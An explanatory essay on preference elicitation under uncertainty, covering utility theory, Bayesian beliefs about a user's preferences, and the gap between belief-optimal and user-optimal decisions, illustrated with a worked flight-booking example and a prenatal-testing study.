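# Uncertainty about a user's utility and the user's actual preferences in preference elicitation

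## Deciding for someone whose preferences are not fully known

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants so that a system can make or recommend a decision for them. These decisions range in importance from the order of products on a shopping site to the choice of a medical treatment. The system almost always has only partial information about the person's preferences. It represents this information as a belief, a probability distribution over the preferences the person might have. It picks the option that looks best under that belief and asks questions to narrow the belief down. Because the belief describes the system's information rather than the person's actual preferences, the option that looks best under it can be a poor one for that person.

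One shortcut is to assume that everyone wants roughly the same thing. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) describes how clinicians often scored outcomes with a single "universal" set of values for all patients, which led to the blanket advice that every pregnant woman over 35 should have prenatal testing. The two tests then available raised the risk of miscarriage. Chajewska and colleagues found that the best choice depended a good deal on how a woman felt about that risk and about the risk of having a child with Down's syndrome, so the same advice was bound to be wrong for some women.

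### From preferences to numbers

In decision theory, to prefer A to B is to judge A more desirable or choice-worthy than B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) starts from two conditions on preferences. Completeness means that the person can compare any two options. Transitivity means that if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. If both conditions hold and the list of options is finite, we can give each option a number so that a preferred option always has a higher number. Only the order of the numbers matters, so for three options, 1, 2 and 300 would do as well as 1, 2 and 3.

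When outcomes depend on chance, a ranking of them is not enough to choose for someone, because the gaps between their scores also matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Suppose staying dry without an umbrella scores 10, staying dry with one scores 5 and getting wet scores 0. Taking the umbrella gives 5 whatever the weather, while leaving it gives an expected score of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so taking it is better. If the scores are instead 8, 4 and 2, the ranking is the same, but leaving the umbrella gives 4.4 and taking it gives 4, so leaving it is better.

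Those weighted sums are expected utilities. A utility function *u* gives each outcome a number, and the expected utility of an option adds up, over everything that might result from it, the probability of the outcome times its utility:

EU(option) = Σ P(outcome given option) × *u*(outcome)

A function *u* counts as a person's utility function if ranking risky options by this sum reproduces the person's own ranking of them.

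The classic way to measure the gaps is the standard gamble. The person chooses between a certain outcome and a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability *p* and the worst with probability 1 − *p*. The utility of the certain outcome is the value of *p* at which the person is indifferent between the two, on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best.

Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example holidays), and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Then Bangkok has utility 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. Another traveller with the same order of preference might already be indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is 1/10, which would make Bangkok hardly better than Amsterdam for that traveller.

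John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that a function of this kind fits preferences over gambles exactly when those preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy continuity and independence. Continuity means that if B lies between A and C, some gamble on A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence means that mixing the same third prize, in the same proportion, into two options does not reverse the preference between them. Many people violate independence in a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s, often without seeming foolish. Anyone who speaks of a user's *true utility*, the function that describes what that user prefers, therefore assumes that the user's preferences meet these conditions.

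The choice of 0 and 1 as endpoints is also arbitrary. If Amsterdam scores 1 and Cardiff scores 5, Bangkok scores 4, which is still three quarters of the way up. Each new score is four times the old one plus one, and every comparison between gambles comes out as before. In general, *a* × *u* + *b*, with *a* positive, represents the same preferences as *u*, much as Fahrenheit and Celsius record the same temperatures. This freedom to choose the zero point and the size of the unit is harmless with a single utility function, but it causes trouble once a system averages over several.

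### Weights in place of a long list

A utility function over many outcomes is a long list of numbers. Designers usually shorten it by assuming a formula with a few blanks, and the numbers that fill the blanks are the utility parameters. The simplest formula is a weighted sum. Give every flight a score for cheapness and a score for speed, both between 0 and 1, and set:

*u*(flight) = (weight on price × cheapness) + (weight on time × speed)

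Suppose flight A is cheap and slow, with cheapness 1 and speed 0, flight B is expensive and fast, with cheapness 0 and speed 1, and flight C scores 0.7 on both. A user who puts a weight of 0.8 on cheapness and 0.2 on speed gets a utility of 0.8 from A, 0.2 from B and 0.7 from C. The main attraction of these weights is that they also determine how the user would rank any new flight.

Researchers use flight booking to test real systems. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) represents a traveller as a set of weights on carrier, price and other features. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) gave simulated travellers a preference on each of four features: departure time, duration, number of stops and price. One of their sample menus has a $100 flight with two stops that takes ten and a quarter hours, a $750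 direct flight that takes under four and a half, and, in between, a $370 flight with one stop. The follow-up by Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, explains how utility is calculated. Each weight takes one of five values from −1 to 1, and a flight's utility is the sum of its four features, each multiplied by its weight. This gives 625 possible combinations of weights. Qiu and colleagues use 624 travellers, presumably leaving out the one whose weights are all zero.

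The choice of utility formula is itself an assumption about the user, and it may be wrong. For example, a weighted sum cannot represent the preferences of someone who minds a stopover only when travelling with children.

### Why systems do not ask for everything

Running the standard gamble on every outcome could in principle remove a system's uncertainty about a user's utilities, but it can take hundreds of questions. In the prenatal-testing problem, each outcome combines five things, including which test the woman had, whether she lost the pregnancy and whether she could have another. More than seventy outcomes remained after Chajewska and colleagues excluded the impossible and very rare combinations. Each one needs a series of gambles in which the probability shifts until the patient changes her mind, so at five questions per outcome the interview would exceed 350. Patients tire long before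 that. They also need training before they can answer, a significant share still contradict themselves, and different methods of asking produce very different numbers for the same person.

People still find such questions difficult. In *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures* (Robinson, Breckons and colleagues, 2025), 302 members of the British public chose between, for example, ten years with a given pattern of seizures and a gamble between ten years of perfect health and a painless death within a week. Although the researchers had cut the number of health states to ten to reduce the burden on participants, 56 per cent found the tasks difficult or a little difficult. Only 3 per cent reported not understanding them. Choosing a flight is easier than weighing a chance of death. The answers also varied widely. Life with one mild seizure a year had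 an average utility of 0.504, with a standard deviation of 0.361 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of that variation will be confusion and some real disagreement, and a system cannot tell in advance how much of each to expect from a new user.

A good decision rarely requires knowing the user's whole utility function. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) starts from this observation. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a model of making decisions step by step when the true state of affairs is hidden, and here the hidden state is the user's utility function. If no flight on offer has an overnight layover, the user's feelings about overnight layovers don't affect which flight to book. Knowing some other preferences could improve the choice only slightly, and a question about them may take more of the user's time and effort than the answer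 is worth. The model therefore includes a penalty for every question.

### Belief, query and response model

A system that stops before learning the full utility function needs a way to represent what it has learned so far. Chajewska and colleagues proposed treating the user's utility function as a random variable and keeping a probability distribution over it. This distribution is the system's belief, called the prior before an answer and the posterior after it. A clinic might take its prior from the recorded utilities of earlier patients. Qiu and colleagues gave all 624 of their travellers equal prior probability. A system can also have a prior that nobody chose. In *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) report that language models without special training often assume everyone wants the cheapest option.

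A query is any question or offered choice whose answer gives information about the user's utility. "Do you prefer A to B?" is a query, and so is a standard gamble. In the experiments of Qiu and colleagues, the assistant recommends a flight and then learns which one the traveller chose. That choice serves as an answer, even though the assistant never asks about preferences directly.

To learn from an answer, the system also has to assume a response model, which gives the probability of each possible answer for each utility function the user might have. In the crudest model, responses are noiseless, so the user always names the option with the higher utility. Boutilier instead assumes a fixed chance of a wrong "yes" and a fixed chance of a wrong "no", and sets both at 3 per cent in most of the worked examples.

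Bayes' rule then joins the pieces. For every utility function *u*,

posterior(*u*) is proportional to P(answer given query and *u*) × prior(*u*)

and dividing by the total makes the results sum to one. Say a system thinks a traveller is thrifty with probability 0.6 and hurried with probability 0.4, and asks whether they would rather have the cheap flight A or the fast flight B. Suppose either kind of traveller gives the wrong answer one time in ten. The traveller says A. The thrifty hypothesis now has 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and the hurried one 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, so the probability of "thrifty" rises to 0.54 / 0.58, or about 0.93. Had the traveller said B, it would have fallen to about 0.14. Neither answer brings certainty, because the response model leaves room for a slip.

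A fixed error rate doesn't account for people making more mistakes when the options are almost equally good. The logistic response model, one of those in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019), does so by making the chance of choosing an option proportional to *e* raised to the power *u*/τ, where *u* is the option's value to the user and the "temperature" τ sets how erratic the user is. With τ at 0.5, a user who values A at 1, B at 0 and C at 0.7 picks A over B 88 per cent of the time but A over C only 65 per cent. The chance of a mistake falls to zero as τ approaches zero.

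This fits what Chajewska and colleagues say of standard gambles, where answers are least reliable close to the point of indifference. For comparisons between products, *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) raises the possibility that two items can also be too far apart, leaving the user with no common ground on which to compare them. A related model with a constant noise setting favours questions about widely separated items. If such items are hard to compare, a system built that way would favour questions that its users answer badly.

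### Three flights and two possible users

A small case puts all of this in one place. An assistant must book one of the three flights above for a user it has not yet asked anything. It takes the user to be one of two kinds: thrifty, with all the weight on price, or hurried, with all the weight on time. Its prior is 0.6 for thrifty. The weighted-sum formula then gives these utilities:

| | Assistant's probability | Flight A (cheap, slow) | Flight B (dear, fast) | Flight C (in between) |
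|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thrifty user | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Hurried user | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |

Each row has its own scale, from 0 for that user's worst flight to 1 for the best. The 0.7 for C comes from a standard gamble. A thrifty user is indifferent between C for certain and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of A and a 30 per cent chance of B. A hurried user is indifferent between C for certain and the same gamble with A and B swapped.

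If the assistant knew which row described the user, it could read off the best flight, but it has only the first column. Which flight should it book, and how much worse might that flight be for the user than the one they would have chosen?

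## What the uncertainty is about and whose it is

In that table, the probabilities describe what the assistant knows, and the utilities describe the two users it might be serving. The 0.6 does not correspond to anything in the user's preferences.

If the assistant learns that the user paid extra for a faster flight last month, it should lower its 0.6, but the user's utilities for A, B and C don't change. Two assistants with different records can both reason correctly and still hold different beliefs about the same user at the same moment, even though the user has only one utility function.

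In *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, Houlding (2008) calls the unknown quantity that determines a person's true preferences their "state of mind". A person's state of mind stays the same while beliefs about it change, and they cannot choose it, just as they cannot decide whether they really prefer apples to bananas. This assumes that users have settled preferences, but some do not.

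Probabilities come into a booking in other ways too, and it is easy to take one for another:

| Example | What the probability describes | What would remove the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| "This user is thrifty with probability 0.6" | The assistant's information about one user | Learning more about that user |
| "Travellers miss this connection half the time" | The journey | Seeing how the journey turns out |
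| "60 per cent of travellers are thrifty" | A group of people | Nothing, since it is a count; the doubt is about who is who |
| "This user picks A nine times in ten" | The user's answers | Knowing what lay behind each answer |
| "I would probably sleep on a night flight" | The user's information about themselves | Taking a night flight |

### Chance in the journey

Suppose a direct flight always takes eight hours. A connecting route takes five hours if the traveller makes the connection and ten if not, with equal probability, so it averages seven and a half hours. Let five hours have utility 1 and ten hours utility 0. A traveller who minds every extra hour equally gives eight hours a utility of 0.4, so the connecting route, with an expected utility of 0.5, is better for them. Another traveller gives eight hours a utility of 0.6 and so prefers the direct flight.

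The second traveller is risk-averse, meaning that they accept a longer average journey to avoid the chance of a very long one. Both travellers prefer shorter journeys and agree about the odds. They differ only in the utility they assign to eight hours. *Efficiently Computing the Quasiconcave Envelope with Incomplete Information* (2020) makes the same distinction in expected utility theory, where the utility function represents a person's tastes and attitude to risk, and the probabilities represent their beliefs about the world. A system that has the utility function right should therefore not adjust again for the user's dislike of risk, because that would count it twice.

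A system's caution can look like risk aversion in the user. Suppose the assistant doesn't know whether its user is thrifty or hurried, and books flight C, the one in between, to be safe. Someone who saw only the booking might conclude that the user dislikes taking chances, even though none of the three flights involves any chance and neither kind of user likes C best.

The two differ in what information would change the choice. If the assistant learned which kind of user it had, it would drop C. If it learned everything about the risk-averse traveller's preferences, it would still book the direct flight, and only information about the connection could change that. Confusing the two does harm when a second system learns from the assistant's bookings, because it would infer a preference for middling flights that no user has.

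### A crowd and one traveller

Suppose that 60 of a travel agency's last 100 customers were thrifty and 40 were hurried. Their average weights are 0.6 on price and 0.4 on time. A customer with those weights would not be typical, because they would behave unlike any of the 100.

One offer raises a flight's speed score by 0.2 and lowers its cheapness score by 0.1. The average customer accepts it, gaining 0.08 and losing 0.06. A second offer raises speed by 0.1 and lowers cheapness by 0.2, and the average customer refuses it because the gain is 0.04 and the loss 0.12. Thrifty customers refuse both offers and hurried ones accept both. If the agency uses the average customer to predict the answers, it will get exactly one of the two wrong for every customer.

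The average weights are still useful for ranking items, though it is a mistake to treat them as a description of an actual user. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* also scores items with a weighted sum, so an item's expected utility equals its utility under the average weights.

Economists used to do something similar with whole markets. In the Nobel lecture *Economic Choices* (2000), Daniel McFadden recalls that before the 1960s applied work usually treated market behaviour as the scaled-up behaviour of one "representative agent". McFadden's alternative, which he describes in Access Magazine, starts from differences in people's tastes. When the cost of one option rises, people switch away from it at different points, so the share choosing it changes predictably even though each person either switches or doesn't.

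The 60/40 split doesn't make any customer 60 per cent thrifty, either. The assistant can use the split as its prior for a new customer, provided it knows nothing that sets that customer apart. Suppose 30 of the hundred were travelling at an employer's expense, and only 6 of those were thrifty. If the assistant knows that the new customer's employer is paying, its prior that the customer is thrifty should be 0.2. The prior changes because the assistant has a better comparison group, not because any customer's preferences have changed.

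### When answers vary

Suppose we ask each of the hundred customers once whether they would rather have A or B, and 60 say A. There might be 60 thrifty customers and 40 hurried ones, or all hundred might have the same slight preference for A and each pick it with probability 0.6.

Random utility models are the standard tool for data like this. In *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation*, Train describes a person deciding whether to buy a new product. The buyer's net benefit is *V* + ε, where *V* is the part the researcher can calculate from what they observe and ε is the part they can't see. The person buys if the sum is positive. If ε follows a logistic distribution, the probability of buying is the same as in the logistic response model with τ = 1 and a value of 0 for not buying, so a *V* of 0.4 gives a probability of about 0.6. In Train's reading, *V* and ε fully determine the choice,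 and the probability comes from the researcher's ignorance of ε. A thrifty traveller who pays for the fast flight to reach a sick relative has not made a mistake, but the choice will look like one to an assistant that sees only prices and times.

The other reading is that people really do choose partly at random. Lecture slides from EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, compare the two readings to the disagreement between Bohr and Einstein over whether nature itself is random.

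We can tell a mixed crowd from a wavering one by asking every customer the same question twice, but not by asking only once. If each customer is firmly thrifty or firmly hurried, all of them repeat their first answer. If they all pick A with probability 0.6 each time, only 52 per cent do (0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52). In practice, people may remember their first answer and stick to it, which would make them look firmer than they are.

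How much an assistant should learn from an answer depends on which crowd the user belongs to. A single "A" identifies a thrifty customer in the first crowd, but it doesn't distinguish one customer from another in the second, because they are all alike. Real data probably mix the two. *Dissecting the random component of utility* reviews evidence that the unexplained part of people's choices varies within individuals as well as between them, and treats differences between people as only one component of it. An assistant that attributed every unexpected answer to taste would become confident too quickly.

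The terminology is confusing. *Distributionally Preference Robust Optimization in Multi-Attribute Decision Making* (2022) uses "random utility function" for the various preferences that one decision maker might have, and explains that the established term refers to variation among customers or to random shocks to particular products.

### Users who do not yet know what they like

A traveller who has never taken a night flight may not know whether they would sleep on one, so even an honest and careful answer to an assistant's question is a guess. Cyert and DeGroot (1987) point out in *Adaptive Utility* that decision theory normally allows new information to change a person's probabilities but not their utilities. In their theory, developed from the 1970s onwards, people are uncertain about their utility functions. People form an expectation of how much they will like something, try it, and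 use Bayes' rule to revise their expectations based on how much they liked it.

Houlding takes this seriously because test drives and free samples would be pointless if customers already knew their tastes. Houlding also describes some evidence from purchases, an analysis by Erdem and Keane of three years of detergent buying by 3,000 American households. A model in which shoppers try unfamiliar brands partly to learn about them did slightly better than one in which they buy whatever seems best at the time. This support is modest, though people perhaps have little to discover about their own tastes in detergent. *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility* (1987), also by Cyert and DeGroot, treats such early exploration as an investment that yields information.

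The user's uncertainty can differ from the assistant's. The assistant might know exactly how unsure the traveller is about night flights and still not know whether the traveller would sleep on one. It might even predict this better than the traveller, if it has records of similar travellers who tried a night flight. But asking the traveller repeatedly will not produce information that the traveller doesn't have.

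Not knowing one's tastes can also lead to cautious choices. Houlding imagines someone choosing between an apple, which they know has a utility of 1, and a banana, which they have never eaten. In one version, the banana is equally likely to turn out to have a utility of about 0.31, 1 or 1.41. The average is about 0.90, so they take the apple. Houlding calls this trial aversion, to distinguish it from risk aversion. The outcome involves no chance, since anyone who picks the banana is certain to get it. An observer could mistake this person for someone who knows bananas and slightly dislikes them, although trying a free banana might change only the first person's choice.

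Houlding's formal definition is less convincing than the example because it depends on arbitrary labels. It numbers the possible tastes 1, 2 and 3 and compares the average utility with the utility at the average number. Different numbers could make the same person count as neutral, even though they would not change the choice of the apple.

Houlding disagrees with Cyert and DeGroot about how much of human behaviour the theory explains. Cyert and DeGroot see passing fashions as consumers revising their beliefs about what they like, while Houlding thinks it more likely that their actual tastes have changed. The two explanations are hard to tell apart from purchases alone, since in both cases people stop buying what they used to buy. Cyert and DeGroot also thought that learning about one's own preferences might explain why people violate independence in Allais's pairs of choices. Houlding objects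 that this would require people to learn what they like merely from being offered the gambles.

### Utilities as random variables

Chajewska and Koller (2000), in *Utilities as Random Variables*, show how to build a prior for a new patient's utilities from other people's. The random variable in the title is the utility a person assigns to an outcome, such as losing a healthy pregnancy because of an early test. Each woman has her own fixed value, and the variable is random because it depends on which woman comes into the clinic.

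Their model assumes that the population contains several types of people, and that nobody knows in advance who belongs to which. A person's utility function is a weighted sum of simple building blocks, each of which depends on only a few features of the outcome. Within a type, the weights follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. The answers that people give also contain errors, so for each outcome *o*,

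reported *u*(*o*) = Σ *w*ⱼ × *h*ⱼ(*o*) + error

where the *h*ⱼ are the building blocks and the *w*ⱼ are that person's weights. Differences between people therefore enter through the weights, and slips in answering enter through the error term.

To fit the model, a computer starts with a guess at the average and spread of the weights in each type. It uses this guess to estimate each person's probable type and weights, then uses those estimates to improve the guess. It repeats these two steps until the numbers stop changing.

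Chajewska and Koller applied this to interviews with 51 women at a prenatal diagnosis centre in San Francisco, who had given utilities for 22 outcomes. Of the models with one, two and three types, the model with three fitted best. They warn that the database is too small to show the true structure of the population's preferences, and their simulations suggest they are right. With two types of simulated people and only 12 outcomes, samples of 10 to 100 people always led to the same pair of structures, whatever the true structure was. It took 1,000 to 5,000 people to recover the true structure or one very close to it.

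For a new patient, the distribution fitted to earlier patients becomes the prior, and her answers update it. Suppose earlier patients' utilities for some outcome average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and errors in answering also have a standard deviation of 0.2. If she says 0.9, the best estimate is 0.7, halfway between the average and her answer. If she says 0.9 again, and the second error is independent of the first, the estimate rises to about 0.77.

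This pull towards the average is useful when people often misreport their utilities. In simulations, estimates that used the prior were closer to the true weights than estimates from the answers alone. But the simulated people came from the distribution that the model had learned, so the simulations did not test a prior learned from the wrong population. The pull also worsens the estimate for a woman whose utility really is 0.9, because other women differ from her. Chajewska and Koller suggest using the model to spot people with unusual answers and asking them more questions to check that they meant what they said.

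The method also assumes that the new patient is an independent draw from the population that supplied the data. The 51 women had all come to a counselling session undecided about which test to have, if any, and had completed the interview; 19 others in the study are not in the data. A woman who had already ruled out testing might have quite different utilities, and a badly wrong prior can still distort the system's estimate of them after she has answered questions.

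Chajewska and Koller mention that people who have lived through an outcome tend to give it a higher utility than people who only imagine it. A clinic that took its prior from women with that experience would start from a higher utility than most new patients would give, and it isn't obvious which one the clinic should use to guide a new patient's treatment.

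## The best decision under the belief and the best decision for the user

Which of the three flights is best depends on whose information goes into the calculation. In Boutilier's notation, *d* is a decision, *u* is a utility function and *P* is the system's belief. For a user with utility function *u*, the earlier formula for expected utility becomes

EU(*d*, *u*) = Σ Pr(outcome given *d*) × *u*(outcome)

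The *user-optimal decision* is the one with the highest EU(*d*, *u*) when *u* is the user's true utility function. The assistant can't calculate this because it doesn't know which *u* is the true one. It can only average over the candidates:

EU(*d*, *P*) = Σ *P*(*u*) × EU(*d*, *u*)

The sum runs over every utility function the user might have, and becomes an integral if these functions form a continuous range. The *belief-optimal decision* is the one with the highest EU(*d*, *P*). The true utility function is only one of the candidates in the sum, so two users with opposite tastes get the same booking if the assistant has the same information about both.

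### Averaging the utilities first

Scoring every option under every candidate could take a long time, but there is a shortcut. Putting the first formula inside the second gives

EU(*d*, *P*) = Σ over *u* of *P*(*u*) × [Σ over outcomes of Pr(outcome given *d*) × *u*(outcome)]

The order of adding makes no difference, and the probability of an outcome given *d* is the same whatever the user's tastes. We can therefore add over the candidates first:

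EU(*d*, *P*) = Σ over outcomes of Pr(outcome given *d*) × [Σ over *u* of *P*(*u*) × *u*(outcome)]

The expression in brackets is now the average utility of one outcome under the belief. If *ū* is the function that gives every outcome its average utility, the whole formula becomes

EU(*d*, *P*) = EU(*d*, *ū*)

The belief-optimal decision is therefore the one that would be best for a user whose utility function was *ū*. This holds because expected utility is a weighted sum of the utilities and so is linear in *u*. Chajewska and colleagues use this result to solve their prenatal-testing problem once, with the mean utility of each outcome, instead of once for every possible patient. The shortcut fails if the probabilities of outcomes depend on the user's preferences, for instance if travellers who hate hurrying also miss more connections.

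The average utilities are enough to choose an option, but they don't show how good the choice is for the user. Suppose one assistant is certain that its user puts a weight of 0.6 on price and 0.4 on time. Another thinks its user is thrifty with probability 0.6 and hurried with probability 0.4. Both calculate the same average utility for every flight, so they book the same one. It is the favourite flight of the first assistant's user, but the next calculation shows that it isn't the favourite of the second assistant's user, whether that user is thrifty or hurried.

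### Which flight the assistant books

With a probability of 0.6 for thrifty, the expected utilities are:

- Flight A: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6
- Flight B: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4
- Flight C: 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.7

The assistant books C. A thrifty user would have chosen A and a hurried one B, and either flight would have given its user a utility of 1. The *loss* from a decision is the difference between what the user could have had and what they get:

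loss(*d*, *u*) = EU(user-optimal decision, *u*) − EU(*d*, *u*)

Averaging the loss over the belief gives the *expected loss*, which is the system's own estimate of how far it falls short.

| Flight booked | Loss to a thrifty user | Loss to a hurried user | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Choosing the one flight that is certain not to be the best has the same structure as a well-known case devised by the philosopher Frank Jackson. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* works through the case with numbers. A doctor, Jill, has three drugs for a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it and the other will kill the patient, but Jill can't tell which is which. If a cure is worth 100, relief 90 and death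 −100, drug A has an expected utility of 90 and the others have 0. Jill ought to prescribe drug A, even though she knows that one of the other two would be better.

The encyclopedia distinguishes two senses of "ought". In the objective sense, Jill ought to prescribe whichever drug is the cure. In the sense relative to her beliefs or evidence, she ought to prescribe drug A. The user-optimal and belief-optimal decisions differ in the same way. Jackson's case also counts against the rule of picking whatever is most likely to be best. For the traveller, that rule picks flight A, which has a 0.6 probability of being best but is the worst flight on the list if the user is in a hurry.

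Jill is unsure what the drugs do, whereas the assistant is unsure what its user values. A passage published by the Happier Lives Institute gives a version of Jill's case in which the uncertainty is about values. A person has a credence of 0.51 in one moral theory and 0.49 in another. The best option under each theory is terrible under the other, and a third option is almost the best under both. Following the more credible theory means accepting a 49 per cent chance of doing something terrible, and many people think the third option is the right choice.

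### When the uncertainty does more harm, or none

With these three flights, the assistant books the compromise, C, when the probability it assigns to the user being thrifty is between 0.3 and 0.7. Above 0.7 it books A, and below 0.3 it books B.

When the probability that the user is thrifty is 0.9, the expected utilities are 0.9 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.7 for C, so the assistant books A. Thrifty users get their favourite flight and lose nothing. Hurried users get their worst flight and lose 1, compared with 0.3 when the assistant booked C. The expected loss still falls from 0.3 to 0.1, because hurried users are rare.

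Sometimes the assistant can make the best decision for the user despite its uncertainty. Suppose it knows that the user puts a weight of either 0.8 or 0.9 on price and the rest on time. Flight A has a utility of 0.8 or 0.9, B has 0.2 or 0.1, and C has 0.7 either way. A is best in both cases, so the assistant can book it without finding out which weight is correct.

Between these extremes, a system can often miss the user's favourite and still lose the user little utility. Suppose the weight on price is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.95. The average is 0.75, so the assistant books A. There is a 37.5 per cent chance that the user's weight is below 0.7, in which case they would have preferred C. Even then they lose at most 0.15, and the expected loss over the whole range is about 0.03.

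*Regret Equals Integrated Covariance* (Aldridge, 2026) measures how much uncertainty there can be about a user's utility before it causes a loss. The original thrifty and hurried candidates have an average weight on price of 0.6, where C is the best flight. If both candidates start at that average and move gradually back to their original weights, the thrifty candidate's weight reaches 0.7 a quarter of the way back, and A ties with C. Until then, C is the best flight for both candidates, so the uncertainty causes no loss of utility. Aldridge calls this fraction, one quarter in this example, the decision-stability margin. When the weight was either 0.8 or 0.9, the margin was 1 because A stayed best all the way.

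### What it would be worth to know the user's utility

If the assistant could learn the user's true utility function before booking, it would book A for a thrifty user and B for a hurried one, and either user would get a utility of 1. Without that knowledge, it books C, which has an expected utility of 0.7. Learning the utility function is therefore worth 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, the same as the expected loss from booking C.

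The two numbers are always equal. Let *d\** be the belief-optimal decision. Its expected loss is the average, over the belief, of

[highest EU available under *u*] − EU(*d\**, *u*)

The average of a difference is the difference of the averages, so this equals

average of [highest EU available under *u*] − EU(*d\**, *P*)

The first term is what the system expects to achieve if it learns *u* before deciding, and the second is what it expects if it decides now. Decision analysts call the difference the expected value of perfect information. Aldridge uses the same equality for problems of minimising an objective that is linear in the unknown quantities, and traces the value of the information to how the best decision changes with those quantities. If the same flight were best under all possible weights, learning the weights would be worth nothing. Users' answers seldom reveal a whole utility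 function, but a similar rule applies to them. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) shows that a piece of information is worth the expected loss from keeping the old decision after receiving it.

Some of a system's expected loss may come from using its belief badly. For any decision *d*,

expected loss of *d* = [EU(*d\**, *P*) − EU(*d*, *P*)] + value of perfect information

If the assistant had booked A, its expected loss would be 0.4. Of this, 0.1 would come from not booking C, which better calculation can remove, and 0.3 from not knowing the user's utility, which only information about the user can remove. Because the value of perfect information is the same for every decision *d*, the decision with the highest expected utility always has the lowest expected loss.

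Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, apply this split to a language model that moves through a small grid to collect a key and open a door. The uncertainty is about the state of the grid, such as the model's own position. They estimated the model's beliefs from its internal activity and its values from its moves. Before the model reasoned about a move, its expected loss averaged 0.681, of which 0.467 came from moves that did not fit its beliefs and 0.214 from uncertainty. After reasoning, the total was 0.582, with 0.268 from such moves and 0.314 from uncertainty. The moves fitted the beliefs much better, but the total fell by only about 0.1 because the estimated beliefs had become less certain in a way that mattered more to the choice.

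### The case for acting on the belief

Why should an assistant book C if it knows that its user would prefer something else? The usual argument has four premises:

1. Every user has a true utility function, and it makes sense to average these functions.
2. The belief matches the users. Among all users about whom the assistant has the same information, 60 per cent really are thrifty.
3. The assistant must decide on the information it has, so it can't treat the thrifty users in that group differently from the hurried ones.
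4. The best rule is the one that gives users the highest average utility.

If all four hold, no rule does better than the belief-optimal one. Among 1,000 of these users, 600 are thrifty and 400 hurried. Booking C for everyone gives a total utility of 700, compared with 600 for A and 400 for B. Choosing at random doesn't help. If the assistant matches the population's proportions by booking A for a random 60 per cent of users and B for the others, the total is only 520. If the assistant has different information about different groups, the same reasoning applies within each group.

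The first premise is open to doubt because each candidate's utility scale is partly arbitrary, and changing the scales can change which flight has the highest average. The second premise fails if the prior is wrong. If 800 of the thousand users were thrifty, booking A would have given a total utility of 800, so the assistant's mistaken prior would lower its users' total utility by 100.

The third premise doesn't hold for every system. A website that lists all three flights and lets travellers choose gives each of them a utility of 1, provided they can compare the flights easily. A system can also make no recommendation when it is too uncertain. In *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, Uğurel and Yabe (2026) simulated 250 people choosing leisure trips in an artificial city. With a standard recommender, which ranks places by factors such as popularity, proximity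 and past feedback, the average utility of a trip was 0.089. It rose to 0.242 when the recommender left out any suggestion whose expected regret was too high, sometimes making no suggestion and leaving people to choose for themselves.

The argument also does not excuse a system that ignores information it could use. *The Paradigm Shift From Patient to Health Consumer* objects that many assessments of health treatments still rely on averages although "there is no average patient". This is a good objection to giving everyone the same treatment when doctors could find out what each patient wants. The objection is weaker once a doctor has used everything that can be learned about a patient and still has to choose.

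### Why one user should accept a good average

The fourth premise is harder to defend to the person who gets the booking. A recommender can raise average utility and still leave many people worse off, as happened in the simulation by Uğurel and Yabe. The standard recommender raised average utility from 0.052 to 0.089, but 39.7 per cent of people did worse than they would have by choosing for themselves, and 43.8 per cent did better. That recommender did not maximise expected utility, so the result does not directly test the belief-optimal rule. Even a recommender with perfect knowledge of people's preferences, which raised the average to 0.377, left 27.8 per cent worse off, partly because it did not allow for traffic.

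One defence of choosing C is that it becomes more likely to give the better total outcome as the number of users grows. If the assistant books A for a single user, there is a 60 per cent chance that the user will be better off than with C. If it books A for 100 users, they will be better off in total only if at least 71 of them are thrifty, and the chance of that is under 2 per cent.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rational choice lists several objections to this kind of argument. People make many important decisions only once or a few times, the results of repeated decisions may not be independent, and even a very high probability isn't certainty. *Long-run arguments for maximizing expected utility* shows that the decisions at least don't have to be identical. Total utility is still likely to be close to total expected utility if the uncertainties are independent and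 no single decision has far higher stakes than the others. Earlier choices also must not affect which decisions come later. For example, suppose a gambler starts with £1 and stakes everything on each toss of a fair coin, either tripling the money or losing it all. Every bet is favourable, but the gambler is practically certain to end up with nothing.

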